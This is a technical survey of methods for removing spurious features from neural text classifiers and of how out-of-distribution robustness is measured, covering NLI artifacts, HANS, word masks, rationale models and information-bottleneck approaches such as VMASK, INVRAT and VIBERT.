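# Removing spurious features from neural text classifiers: methods and evidence on out-of-distribution robustness

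## What a spurious feature is and how robustness is measured

A text classifier assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as toxic or harmless for an online comment, or positive or negative for a film review. Neural classifiers learn to do this from labeled examples. A spurious feature, or shortcut, is a property of the text that predicts the label in those examples but is not part of what makes the label correct. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) describes a simple classifier trained on film reviews that gave the name *Spielberg* a large positive weight, because Steven Spielberg's films tend to get good reviews. The name pushes the classifier toward a positive label even when the review is of a bad Spielberg film. *Seagal*, after the martial-arts actor, got a larger negative weight than the word *failure*.

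If the test reviews come from the same source as the training reviews, *Spielberg* predicts praise in both, so a classifier that relies on the name can still score well. The problem shows up on an out-of-distribution (OOD) test, where the data come from another domain or cues and labels are paired differently than in training.

### From text to label

In a neural text classifier, an encoder turns the text into a representation, which is a vector of numbers, and a final layer turns that vector into a score for each label. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) uses a very simple version of this design. The encoder is DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, and the representation has 768 numbers. The final layer multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the products.

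Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization (ERM). It picks the parameters θ that minimize the average loss over all the training data pooled together,

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where xᵢ is a text, yᵢ its correct label, f_θ the classifier and ℓ a penalty for wrong or unconfident predictions. Nothing in the formula separates the reason for a label from something that merely tends to accompany it. Any property that lowers the average will do.

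### A toy example

Suppose a task has two equally common labels, and every text contains two cues, each of which points to one label or the other. The genuine cue agrees with the correct label 85% of the time, in training and everywhere else. The shortcut agrees with it 95% of the time in training and 10% of the time at test. Given the correct label, the two cues err independently.

| | Share of training data | Share of test data |
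|---|---|---|
| Both cues right | 80.75% | 8.5% |
| Only the shortcut right | 14.25% | 1.5% |
| Only the genuine cue right | 4.25% | 76.5% |
| Both cues wrong | 0.75% | 13.5% |

The genuine cue and the shortcut disagree on 18.5% of the training data, and the shortcut is right in 77% of those cases (14.25 out of 18.5). ERM therefore favors a predictor that follows the shortcut whenever the two disagree, since that gives the highest training accuracy. This predictor scores 95% in training and 10% at test. A predictor that used only the genuine cue would score 85% on both, which is ten points lower in training but 75 points higher at test.

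The genuine cue still affects the classifier's confidence, but it never changes the answer. If the cues take the values +1 and −1 and the final layer minimizes the usual log loss, each cue's weight is its log-odds, which is ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94 for the shortcut and ln(0.85/0.15) ≈ 1.73 for the genuine cue. The classifier is then 99% confident when the cues agree and 77% confident when they disagree.

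A shortcut is dangerous when it predicts the label better than the genuine cue does in training. If the shortcut had agreed with the label only 80% of the time, the classifier would have relied on the genuine cue whenever the two disagreed, and the shortcut would have done little harm. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing tells you about another. In training, the shortcut carries about 0.71 bits about the label and the genuine cue about 0.39, so a method that discards the least informative feature would discard the genuine cue first.

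### Correlation, use and relevance

People who call a cue "spurious" tend to conflate three claims, none of which implies either of the others. The first is that the cue and the label occur together in the data more often than they would by chance. The second is that the classifier's prediction would change if the cue were absent. The third is that, in the task itself, the cue plays no causal part in making the label correct.

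The correlation between a feature and a label can be measured by counting how often they occur together. Much of this counting has been done on natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral to it. The standard corpus is MNLI, which contains 433,000 sentence pairs from ten genres of written and spoken English (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017, *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*). In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) measured how strongly cues in MNLI are associated with labels, using the odds ratio, which is the odds of a label when the cue is present divided by the odds when it is absent. Negation words in the hypothesis have an odds ratio of 2.86 for contradiction.

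To find out whether a classifier *uses* a cue, one has to intervene on the input. Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model make minimal edits that removed the cue and kept the correct label, then measured how much the classifier's probabilities changed. They tested BERT, a pretrained encoder, and RoBERTa, a successor with more pretraining. Both used the negation words. Removing three rarer contradiction cues, with odds ratios from 3.35 to 8.05, changed BERT's probabilities but barely changed RoBERTa's, although both had trained on the same data. The test did not show that either model used the cue with the highest odds ratio, 10.01, which pairs a word like *always* in the premise with one like *never* in the hypothesis. This null result is less certain than RoBERTa's on the three rarer cues. The average drop in probability was 7.4 points, more than for some cues that passed, and the pattern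 occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples.

Whether a feature is relevant to the label is harder to establish, because counting can't settle it. Ravuru and Srivastava's formal definition of a spurious correlation covers any attribute that shifts the probability of a label, so it would also include *wonderful* in a film review. They leave such cases to later stages of their method. Wang and Culotta had two annotators judge words, counting a word as genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect it to be a determining factor in the label. The annotators agreed on 96% of words. Wang and Culotta also looked for sentences in the data with similar contexts but different words, and compared their labels. For example, a clause about the direction of *spielberg* has the same label as a similar one about the direction of *kevin*, while a sentence with *refreshing*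 has the opposite label from a similar one with *rare*.

An irrelevant cue can correlate with the label because the two share a cause, because of how the data were selected, or because the label gave rise to the cue. Some words are not simply spurious or relevant. For example, *not* is a shortcut in natural language inference (NLI) data, but it is also often the word that makes a hypothesis contradict its premise, so removing it can do harm.

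### Annotation artifacts in NLI

The negation cue in MNLI comes from how people made the corpus. Crowd workers saw a premise and wrote three hypotheses: one definitely correct, one that might be correct and one definitely incorrect. The quickest way to write a definitely incorrect hypothesis is often to add *not* or *nobody*. SNLI, an older corpus with image captions as premises, used much the same procedure.

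Two groups measured how much such habits reveal about the label by training classifiers without the premise. Without a premise there is nothing to infer from, so these classifiers should do no better than always guessing the most common label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) used fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that uses little more than which words and word pairs a sentence contains. It got 67.0% right on SNLI, where always guessing the most common label gets 34.3%, and about 53% on MNLI. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) tested a neural version on ten datasets, and it beat the most-common-label baseline on six. On one of them, a dataset about semantic roles, it got 86.6% right, compared with 80.6% for the best published system that used the premise.

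Gururangan and colleagues called these patterns annotation artifacts, and they found others besides negation. Entailed hypotheses tend to contain vague words such as *animal* and *outdoors*. Neutral ones tend to add a purpose or a cause. They are also longer, with a median of nine tokens in SNLI, while 60% of entailed hypotheses have seven or fewer. The instructions given to annotators may have caused some of this, since their worked example turned two dogs in a field into "animals outdoors".

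A hypothesis-only score is evidence that cues in the hypothesis correlate with the label, but it does not show that a classifier given both sentences relies on those cues. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues split the test sets into Easy examples, which fastText classified correctly, and Hard examples, which it got wrong. The best of three full NLI models scored 93.4% on Easy examples and 72.7% on Hard ones in SNLI, and 87.6% and 64.1% on the MNLI genres it had trained on. This suggests that the model uses the cues, but an intervention would give stronger evidence, because Hard examples may also be difficult for other reasons.

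Training only on the Hard examples doesn't help much either. Removing every contradiction that contains *no* leaves the word in neutral and entailed pairs, which creates a new artifact that favors those labels. The original artifacts also remain in these corpora for any model trained on them. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that a hypothesis-only model's top contradiction features are *not*, *nobody*, *no* and *never*, with an average confidence of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for neutral and 0.58 for entailment.

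### Lexical overlap and HANS

Some shortcuts depend on both the premise and the hypothesis. "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor", but every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, and MNLI pairs like this are usually labeled entailment. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 training pairs where this lexical-overlap rule gives the right answer and 261 where it fails, so the rule is right 89% of the time when it applies. The exceptions are also less useful for training than they could be, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, and a classifier can get those right with a second shortcut.

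To test what classifiers had learned, McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a set of 30,000 template-made NLI pairs in which word overlap is always high but the premise entails the hypothesis only half the time. HANS covers lexical overlap and two narrower versions of the same rule, in which the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise or a complete clause within it. BERT scored 84% on MNLI. On HANS, it scored between 95% and 99% on pairs where the hypothesis follows from the premise, but only 16%, 4% and 16% on the three rules where it does not, compared with 50% for chance. It scored 0% on the non-entailed pairs that only swapped the subject and object. Crowd workers scored 76% overall, but their errors were split evenly between the two answers.

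The failure had more to do with the data than with the network. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MNLI's training set, about 8% of its size, and BERT's score rose to 100% on every part of HANS with no loss on MNLI. The gain seems to have come partly from removing a shortcut and partly from practice on the templates. When they left certain templates out of the added data, BERT did well on some of the missing ones and got 0% on others. It failed on every entailed passive, probably because the passives that remained in the added data were all non-entailments and BERT had learned to treat the passive as a sign of non-entailment. On another group's test of overlap, built from comparisons such as "X is not more nasty than Y", the extra training raised accuracy on non-entailed pairs from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

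The 2019 figures no longer hold for every pretrained encoder. Ravuru and Srivastava report that RoBERTa reaches 74.5% accuracy on HANS after plain ERM on MNLI. BERT scored about 52% in the same experiments, barely above the 50% that a classifier would get by always answering "entailment".

### Three kinds of OOD test

HANS is a challenge set, a test whose makers choose a shortcut and build examples on which it misleads. Grunenwald and colleagues do the same with artificial shortcuts, which agree with the label 70% of the time in one part of the training data, 90% in another, and never at test. A score far below chance on such a test is hard to explain unless the classifier uses the shortcut. But the test covers only the shortcuts its makers thought of, and the HANS retraining showed that a classifier can pass by learning regularities in the test itself.

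Another approach is to test the classifier on a new domain without changing the cues. MNLI's training set covers only five of its ten genres, so its test data divide into a matched half and a mismatched half. Williams and colleagues report that ESIM, a strong recurrent network of the time, scored 72.3% on the matched half and 72.1% on the mismatched half. This small drop doesn't show that ESIM is robust to spurious features, because the hypothesis-only classifier of Gururangan and colleagues also lost little accuracy, going from 53.9% to 52.3%. The workers' habits stayed the same across genres, so the shortcuts were present in both halves.

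Evaluating a classifier on a different corpus is a harsher test. ESIM trained on MNLI scored 60.7% on SNLI, where the same network trained on SNLI scored 86.7%. Both scores come from the same test set, so the gap cannot be due to a difference in test difficulty. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) notes that a drop between two different test sets may only mean that one of them is harder. Even here, the 26-point gap is not purely a loss of robustness, since the SNLI-trained network could also benefit from SNLI's own artifacts.

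Measuring worst-group accuracy requires no new texts. The evaluator divides the test set by label and by some attribute, such as whether a negation word is present, computes the accuracy in each group, and reports the lowest. In the toy example's training distribution, the shortcut-following predictor has an average accuracy of 95% but a worst-group accuracy of zero, because it misclassifies every text whose shortcut points to the wrong label. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) groups MNLI examples by label and by the presence of *nobody*, *no*, *never* or *nothing*. The rarest group, entailments with a negation word, has 1,521 of 206,175 training examples, but standard models tend to do worst on neutral pairs with a negation word.

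The usual text benchmark of this kind is CivilComments-WILDS, part of Koh and colleagues' collection. It contains 450,000 online comments, each labeled for toxicity and for which of eight demographic identities it mentions. Eight identities and two labels make sixteen overlapping groups. The concern is that a classifier will give a harmless comment a higher toxicity score because it mentions, say, Muslims or gay people. In Ravuru and Srivastava's runs, BERT with plain ERM has an average accuracy of 92.6% but only 59.0% on its worst group. To look for a similar gap, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, collected 397,340 online biographies from 28 occupations, trained classifiers to predict the occupation, and compared how often they recognized the women and the men in each one. Both measurements require knowing in advance which attribute to divide the data by.

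Since the three tests measure different things, a gain on one is weak evidence of a gain on the others. RoBERTa beats BERT by about 22 points on HANS but trails it by 3.3 points on the worst group of CivilComments-WILDS. More pretraining apparently helps models with word order, which they can learn from any large body of text, but doesn't help them separate identity terms from abuse, which often occur together in such text. Koh and colleagues cite a starker case from computer vision, where a method that improved robustness on a standard image dataset consistently reduced it on satellite images.

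### Where a feature can be suppressed

A method can intervene at four points between the text and the label. The earliest is the input, where it can delete or mask words before they reach the encoder. De-Arteaga and colleagues tried the simplest version on their biographies by removing first names, gendered pronouns and titles such as *Mrs*. The gaps between women and men shrank but did not close. With a bag-of-words classifier, the correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women fell from 0.85 to 0.74. Some of the words left in the biographies also indicate gender.

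Deeper in the network, a method can scale or zero some of the hidden dimensions of the representation, which may capture a property that many words express together. It can also leave the encoder unchanged and adjust the weights of the final layer. That would be enough in the toy example, where setting the shortcut's weight of 2.94 to zero raises test accuracy from 10% to 85%. Or it can change the training objective so that using the shortcut no longer lowers the training loss.

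Whatever stage it intervenes at, a removal method needs a way to identify the spurious feature, and the pooled training data in the toy example don't provide one. The two cues in that data differ only in how often they agree with the label, and the shortcut looks better because it agrees more often. The missing information has to come from a person's list of suspect words, pairs of texts that differ in one property, or a second batch of data in which the shortcut agrees with the label 70% of the time while the genuine cue stays at 85%.

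## Masking words with an information bottleneck: VMASK and rationale models

De-Arteaga and colleagues chose by hand which words to delete from the biographies in their dataset. A learned mask between the words and the encoder doesn't need a hand-made list, because training adjusts which words it lets through. ERM alone does little to make the mask block words, since blocking a word that predicts the label tends to raise the training loss. The objective therefore needs a second term that penalizes letting words through, and this term often comes from the information bottleneck.

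### The objective and its two bounds

Let X be the original text, Y its label and Z the text after masking. The information bottleneck looks for the mask that maximizes

I(Z;Y) − β I(Z;X).

The first term is the number of bits the masked text carries about the label, and the second is the number it carries about the original text. The coefficient β ≥ 0 is the penalty on each bit in the second term. When β is zero, masking brings no benefit, and if β is large enough, the best mask blocks the whole text.

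Computing either term exactly would take the probabilities of all possible texts, which nobody has. Chen and Ji (2020), in *Learning Variational Word Masks to Improve the Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, replace each term with a bound that gradient descent can work on. Write q for the probabilities that the data and the mask produce together. The mask depends only on the text, so q(z|x) is the probability that text x turns into masked text z. The first term expands to

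I(Z;Y) = H(Y) + E[log q(y|z)],

where E is an average over the data and the masks, and H(Y) is the entropy of the label, or how uncertain it is before anyone sees the text. The unknown part is q(y|z), the true probability of the label given the masked text. Chen and Ji put the classifier's own estimate, p(y|z), in its place. The average error from this swap is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is never negative. The swap can therefore only lower the total:

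I(Z;Y) ≥ H(Y) + E[log p(y|z)].

Since H(Y) doesn't depend on the network, raising this bound amounts to training the classifier on masked text with the usual log loss.

The second term expands to

I(Z;X) = E[log q(z|x)] − E[log q(z)].

Here the unknown part is q(z), which says how often the masked text z comes up over all texts. Chen and Ji replace it with a prior p₀(z), a distribution they fix in advance. By the same KL argument, this can only raise the total:

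I(Z;X) ≤ E[KL(q(z|x) ‖ p₀(z))].

Putting the two bounds together gives a loss to minimize for each training text x with label y:

−E[log p(y|z)] + β KL(q(z|x) ‖ p₀(z)).

The first part is small when the masked text is enough to predict the label, and the second is small when the masking probabilities for x are close to the prior's, which are the same for any text. Neither part depends on why a word predicts the label, so a bottleneck can keep a strong shortcut and drop a weaker genuine cue.

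### VMASK

Chen and Ji's method, VMASK (variational word masks), adds one layer to a classifier, directly after the embedding layer that turns each word into a vector. For each word in the text, the new layer draws a mask R that is either 0 or 1 and multiplies the word's vector by it, which either sets the vector to zero or leaves it unchanged. A one-layer network computes p, the probability that R is 1, from the word's vector alone, so a given word, such as *plot*, has the same p in every review.

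The prior gives every word a 0.5 chance of getting through. Measured in bits, the KL penalty for one word is then 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) is the entropy of its mask. The 1 is a constant, so lowering the penalty means raising the entropy, and VMASK maximizes

E[log p(y|R,x)] + β H(R|x).

The penalty is one bit for keeping or deleting a word with certainty, 0.28 bits when p is 0.8 or 0.2, and zero when p is 0.5, so p for a useless word drifts toward 0.5 rather than 0. Chen and Ji found this pattern in an LSTM, a recurrent network, trained on Yelp reviews. The ten most frequent words all had masks around 0.5, while the top sentiment words were above 0.8, even rare ones such as *funnest* and *craveable*.

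The penalty also no longer matches the information bottleneck. The second bound applied to the masked text Z, but the entropy term covers only the mask R. If each word were kept with probability 0.5, the penalty would be zero, even though half the words would remain on average and Z would still reveal a lot about X. VMASK therefore penalizes confident masks, whether they keep or drop a word, rather than the amount of text kept.

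Gradients can't pass through a random draw of 0 or 1, so Chen and Ji use the Gumbel-softmax trick, which replaces the draw with a smooth approximation. For each of the two outcomes, it takes the log of its probability and adds random noise, −log(−log u), with u drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. It then divides both sums by a temperature τ and applies a softmax, which turns them into two positive numbers that add up to 1. When τ is low, one number is close to 1 and the other close to 0. Each training step uses a single sample per text. Chen and Ji change the weight of the KL penalty gradually during training so that the masks don't all collapse onto the prior.

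At inference, VMASK multiplies each word's vector by its expected mask, p, instead of sampling a mask. A frequent word with a mask of 0.5 therefore reaches the encoder with its vector halved, and a word is fully removed only if p is zero. Chen and Ji compare the method to word dropout, which deletes random words during training so that the network doesn't depend on any single one. In VMASK, each word has its own dropout rate, 1 − p.

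They tested VMASK on a convolutional network (CNN), an LSTM and BERT, using seven datasets. Among these, IMDB and the two versions of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST-1 with five labels, SST-2 with two) contain film reviews. AG News is for classifying news by topic, TREC for classifying questions by type, and Subj for separating subjective from objective sentences. The table gives test accuracy in percent, without and with VMASK.

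| | CNN | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 89.06 → 90.10 | 88.39 → 90.07 | 91.80 → 93.04 |
| SST-1 | 46.32 → 48.92 | 43.84 → 44.12 | 53.43 → 54.53 |
| SST-2 | 85.50 → 85.78 | 83.74 → 84.35 | 92.25 → 92.26 |
| Yelp | 94.32 → 94.53 | 95.06 → 95.41 | 96.42 → 96.80 |
| AG News | 91.30 → 91.60 | 91.03 → 92.19 | 93.59 → 94.24 |
| TREC | 92.40 → 93.02 | 90.40 → 90.80 | 96.40 → 97.00 |
| Subj | 92.80 → 93.50 | 90.20 → 91.20 | 95.10 → 96.40 |

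All 21 differences are positive, but they average only 0.8 points. BERT's gain on TREC comes to three questions out of 500. The largest gain, 2.6 points for the CNN on SST-1, doesn't appear on the validation set, where accuracy fell from 45.09% to 44.78%.

Chen and Ji were mainly interested in interpretability. In one test, they used LIME, a tool that estimates how much each word contributes to a prediction, to find the five most important words in a text. They then deleted those words and measured how far the classifier's confidence fell. A larger drop means the explanation is more faithful to the classifier. For BERT on SST-2, VMASK raised the average drop from 35.9 to 46.9 points. In another test, they kept only the words with the highest mask values. With just two words per text, the CNN and LSTM made the same prediction as on the full text about 80% of the time, even on IMDB reviews,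 which average 268 words.

These experiments don't test OOD robustness, because the test data come from the same source as the training data. A high mask value for a shortcut such as *Spielberg* could even improve the interpretability scores, since deleting a name that the classifier relies on changes the prediction. Because VMASK uses one mask per word type, it can't keep *not* where it makes a contradiction and mask it where it is an artifact. It also can't single out lexical overlap, which isn't a property of any single word.

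In *E-VarM* (Ge, Hu and colleagues, 2022), the mask network reads the outputs of all of BERT's layers, so the same word can get different masks in different sentences. A second training stage uses a contrastive loss to separate the classes, because a strong bottleneck can make their representations overlap. E-VarM beat plain BERT by 0.9 to 2.6 points on ten datasets, again with test data from the same source as the training data.

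The comparison also showed a weakness in VMASK. On QQP, a duplicate-question task, it scored 86.0%, compared with 90.2% for plain BERT. It also scored two to three points below BERT on QNLI, a question-answering dataset, and COLA, which tests grammaticality. These tasks depend on how words relate to each other, so a mask can safely blur few of them. Context-dependent masks alone recovered only about a point on each dataset. Most of E-VarM's recovery came from the contrastive stage.

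### Rationale models and distracting text

A rationale model removes words from the classifier's input instead of reducing their influence, as VMASK does. Tao Lei, Regina Barzilay and Tommi Jaakkola proposed the basic design in 2016. A selector reads the whole text and picks a small part of it, called the rationale, and a predictor classifies the text from that part alone. The two networks train together to predict the label, with a penalty that keeps the rationale near a target length, often 10% to 30% of the text, and often a second penalty that favors unbroken stretches. Because the predictor receives only the rationale, a shortcut in the unselected text can't affect it directly.

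*Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (Chen, He et al., 2022) tests whether masking helps when someone inserts a distracting sentence at test time. It compares an ordinary BERT classifier with two rationale models built on BERT, VIB and SPECTRA. VIB learns a random mask with an information bottleneck whose prior sets how much text to keep. At inference, it keeps only the highest-scoring words or sentences, which makes it much stricter than VMASK. SPECTRA picks the rationale by solving a small optimization problem with a fixed budget.

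Inserting random words or a sentence from Wikipedia lowered every model's score by only a point or two. The harder attack inserted a sentence close to the task. For example, a positive beer review might get "The tea looks horrible." For FEVER, where the task is to check a claim against a passage, the inserted sentence was an altered version of the claim, so "Jennifer Lopez was married" became "Jason Bourne was unmarried." The table gives scores before and after this attack, averaged over insertion at the start and at the end. The scores are accuracies except on SQuAD, where the task is to find an answer in a passage and the score is F1, which measures overlap with the correct answer.

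| | BERT on full text | VIB | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (claims) | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 |
| MultiRC (questions) | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 63.3 |
| SQuAD (answers) | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 45.5 |
| Beer (appearance) | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 |
| Hotel (cleanliness) | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 |

Chen and colleagues point out that the rationale models' scores drop less under attack than full-text BERT's on four of the five datasets. This is partly because the rationale models start with lower scores. Under attack, both rationale models clearly outscore BERT only on the beer reviews, though VIB also does so on FEVER. All three models score within a point of each other on MultiRC, and BERT still scores highest on SQuAD.

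The hotel task was to judge cleanliness, so the selector should pick words like *dirty*, but it had not learned to distinguish a dirty hotel from a dirty car. When the inserted sentence was "My car is dirty" or "My car is clean," VIB included the adjective in its rationale 98.5% of the time. When the adjective was *old* or *new*, it still did so half the time. The position of the inserted sentence also mattered. On SQuAD, VIB's score fell from 77.1 to 40.9 when the sentence came first, but only to 72.1 when it came last.

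Chen and colleagues found that selectors did worse when trained on rationales that people had marked, on all three datasets where they tried this. VIB's drop grew from 5.2 to 8.8 points on FEVER and from 1.8 to 5.0 on MultiRC. On MultiRC, the supervised selector found more of the relevant sentences, but it also picked the inserted sentence 58.7% of the time, up from 35.8%.

Training on examples of text to ignore did help. The researchers inserted two random Wikipedia sentences into each training passage and penalized the selector for choosing them. VIB's drop on FEVER shrank from 5.2 points to 0.6. It selected the right evidence and avoided the attack in 65% of cases, up from 32%, even though the Wikipedia sentences had nothing to do with the topic. Li, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness for Joint Text Classification and Rationale Extraction*, also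 use human rationales to identify what doesn't matter. They change names, places and numbers only outside the rationales and train the classifier to give the same label. Together with small perturbations of the word vectors during training, this cut the success rate of strong attacks from 96% to 27%.

A distracting sentence differs from a spurious feature in that it appears only at test time, while a spurious feature predicts the label throughout training. A selector that ignores text about tea in a beer review may still select a spurious feature, because the training objective rewards it for doing so.

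### Why the most informative text can be a shortcut

The standard criterion for choosing a rationale is maximum mutual information. Among all parts of the text that are short enough, the selector should pick the part Z with the highest I(Y;Z). Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Rationalization*, show with a small example why this can go wrong. A beer review gets a positive or negative score for smell, and it contains three cues:

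- The sentence about smell, which determines the score and agrees with it 90% of the time.
- The overall verdict, which the smell score influences and which also agrees with it 90% of the time.
- The sentence about palate, which has no direct link to the score. It matches the first two cues when they agree and is a coin flip when they don't. This too works out to 90% agreement with the score.

All three cues carry the same information about the score, so the criterion does not favor the smell sentence. If the palate sentence predicted the score slightly better in training, the criterion would favor it. In the toy example, the shortcut is the more informative cue, so a selector that can keep only one cue would keep the shortcut.

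Chang and colleagues address this with INVRAT, which compares data from different environments, such as two batches of reviews. Suppose that in the second batch, 60% of the smell sentences are positive instead of 50%. A positive smell sentence still comes with a positive score 90% of the time, because the sentence determines the score. But for a positive overall verdict the figure rises to 92.6%, and for a positive palate sentence to 91.2%. Only the smell sentence, the genuine cue, has the same relationship to the score in both batches. INVRAT therefore looks for the most informative rationale for which also knowing the environment would not help predict the label.

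To enforce this, INVRAT trains two predictors, one of which also receives a label for the environment each text comes from. The selector's loss is Lᵢ + λ h(Lᵢ − Lₑ), where Lᵢ is the loss of the predictor without the environment label, Lₑ is the loss of the predictor with it, h is an increasing function and λ is a weight. If the environment label improves prediction, the rationale must contain a cue whose relationship to the class varies across environments, and the second term increases the selector's loss. *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization* (2021) applies the same three-network design to toxic comments.

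Chang and colleagues tested INVRAT on IMDB reviews by inserting a comma or a period as a shortcut. The punctuation agreed with the label 90% of the time in one half of the training data and 70% in the other, but only 10% or 30% at test. The standard rationale model selected the punctuation in 78.24% of test reviews and reached 72.25% accuracy. INVRAT never selected it and reached 87.05%. A predictor that used only the punctuation would have been about 20% accurate, so the standard model must also have relied on other words.

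This is direct evidence that a method can remove a strong shortcut, but the conditions were favorable. The training data was already divided into environments where the shortcut's strength differed. The researchers also tuned both models on validation data in which the punctuation was uninformative, and few people who don't know what the shortcut is will have such data.

"Invariant Rationalization" measured how well 20-word rationales matched the sentences people had marked for each aspect of real beer reviews. For appearance, the F1 score was 12.3 for the standard model, 53.5 for INVRAT, and 14.5 for 3PLAYER, a variant that also tries to select every useful word. Yet 3PLAYER was slightly more accurate than INVRAT (82.6% to 81.3%) on validation reviews, where the aspects were less correlated than in training. A rationale can be mostly about the wrong aspect and still support a good prediction,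 so better overlap with human rationales is weak evidence of better OOD accuracy.

### Replacing the criterion

INVRAT keeps the maximum mutual information criterion and adds a penalty. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* that such penalties are hard to balance. If the penalty's weight is too small, a shortcut still scores better than noise, so the search can move toward the shortcut. If the weight is too large, noise scores nearly as well as the genuine cue.

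The MRD criterion selects as the rationale the part of the text whose removal most changes the predicted label distribution, as measured by KL(P(Y|X) ‖ P(Y|X₋z)), where X₋z is the text without the rationale. The idea is that removing a shortcut doesn't change this distribution as long as the genuine cue is still in the text, so a shortcut would score zero, as a random word would.

This works only if the shortcut adds no information about the label once the genuine cue is known. The toy example fails this condition because its two cues err independently. Removing the shortcut there loses 0.40 bits of information about the label, while removing the genuine cue loses only 0.08, so MRD would select the shortcut. When a text has one cue of each kind, MRD always ranks them in the same order as maximum mutual information, because the difference between the two cues' average scores is the same under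 both criteria. When the condition does hold, MRD makes the search easier, because training doesn't push a selector that starts on noise toward the shortcut.

*D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* (2023), an earlier paper from the same line of work, makes the assumption explicit. It looks for a rationale that makes the rest of the text independent of the label, and proves that such a rationale contains every direct cause of the label, provided that the label has no causal effect on the text. That condition fails in the standard NLI corpora, where workers wrote each hypothesis to fit an assigned label. It also fails in Chang and colleagues' example, where the score influences the overall verdict.

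MRD still finds better rationales in practice. Its largest gain over the 2023 criterion was on beer palate with 10% of the text selected, where F1 overlap with human rationales rose from 53.1 to 63.5, compared with 52.4 for the standard model. However, Liu and colleagues measured this overlap and did not report accuracy on data where the shortcut reverses.

The selector can also create a shortcut that is not in the data. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, give the example of a selector that picks a period from positive beer reviews and something else from negative ones. Periods are equally common in both, but the predictor receives only the selected text, so it learns to treat a period as a sign of a positive review. Its feedback then reinforces the selector's choice, and both networks keep relying on the shortcut. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026)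 describes a similar problem, known as interlocking, in which the predictor must use poor rationales and its feedback then reinforces them.

In the 2025 study, a predictor trained on random snippets making up 10% of each review reached about 95% accuracy on the training data. A predictor trained on full reviews scored only about 58% on the same snippets, so they contained little real sentiment. But the first predictor did poorly on validation data, which suggests that it had partly memorized the snippets. This experiment is weaker evidence of a shortcut created by the selector than the study's second test, in which an extra network, the attacker, searches each review for a snippet that makes the predictor give the wrong label. The attacker succeeded very often against the standard model.

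The remedy, A2I, uses the attacker during training and trains the predictor to give both labels equal probability on the snippets the attacker finds. The attacker's success rate fell to around 50%. On the appearance aspect of beer reviews, with 10% of the text selected, overlap with human rationales rose from 48.8 to 57.8 and accuracy from 79.7% to 82.8%. A2I targets shortcuts that selection creates. If a word predicts the label in the training data itself, training the predictor to ignore it would conflict with the main loss, and the method cannot distinguish genuine predictors from spurious ones.

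*Breaking Free from MMI* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) also drops mutual information from the selector's objective, but for a different reason. It found that once a rationale contains about 60% of the relevant words, adding the rest barely lowers the loss, so the selector stops adding them. It instead trains the selector to maximize the length of the representation vector, which keeps growing as more relevant words are included. Overlap on beer appearance rose from 66.5 to 72.7, compared with 67.1 for A2I. But the vector is long for any feature the network has learned to use, including a shortcut.

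Most of these comparisons treat a good rationale as a sign of a good classifier. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) tested part of that link using human-marked rationales. It measured how much a model's confidence changes when it is given only the rationale, and whether giving models rationale information improves their classifications. Rationales that scored well on the confidence measure did not reliably improve classification.

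## Compressing the sentence representation: VIBERT

VMASK can't single out lexical overlap, but once BERT has encoded the two sentences as one vector, overlap and negation are both patterns in that vector's values. *Variational Information Bottleneck for Effective Low-Resource Fine-Tuning* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2021) introduces VIBERT, which puts the information bottleneck between BERT and the final classifier. The method was mainly meant to reduce overfitting, because a pretrained encoder computes many features irrelevant to the task, and a small training set gives little evidence of which ones matter.

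### A noisy sentence vector

BERT's sentence vector has 768 numbers. In VIBERT, a small network reduces them to K numbers and gives each one a mean μ(x) and a spread σ(x), both of which depend on the text x. During training, the model adds random noise:

z = μ(x) + σ(x) ε,

where ε comes from a standard normal distribution. The classifier receives only z. If the noise is large compared with how much the mean varies between texts, the classifier can't use that number to tell texts apart. For example, if the means are normally distributed with variance v, the number carries ½ log₂(1 + v/σ²) bits about the text. That is half a bit when v equals the noise variance and two bits when v is 15 times as large.

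The loss is the same as for word masks, except that each text has a Gaussian instead of masking probabilities, and the prior, shared by all texts, is also a Gaussian. The KL term falls as the Gaussians for different texts move toward the prior, and therefore toward each other. A larger β penalizes information more heavily, and a smaller K leaves fewer numbers to encode it. At test time, the classifier receives the mean of the text's Gaussian, without noise.

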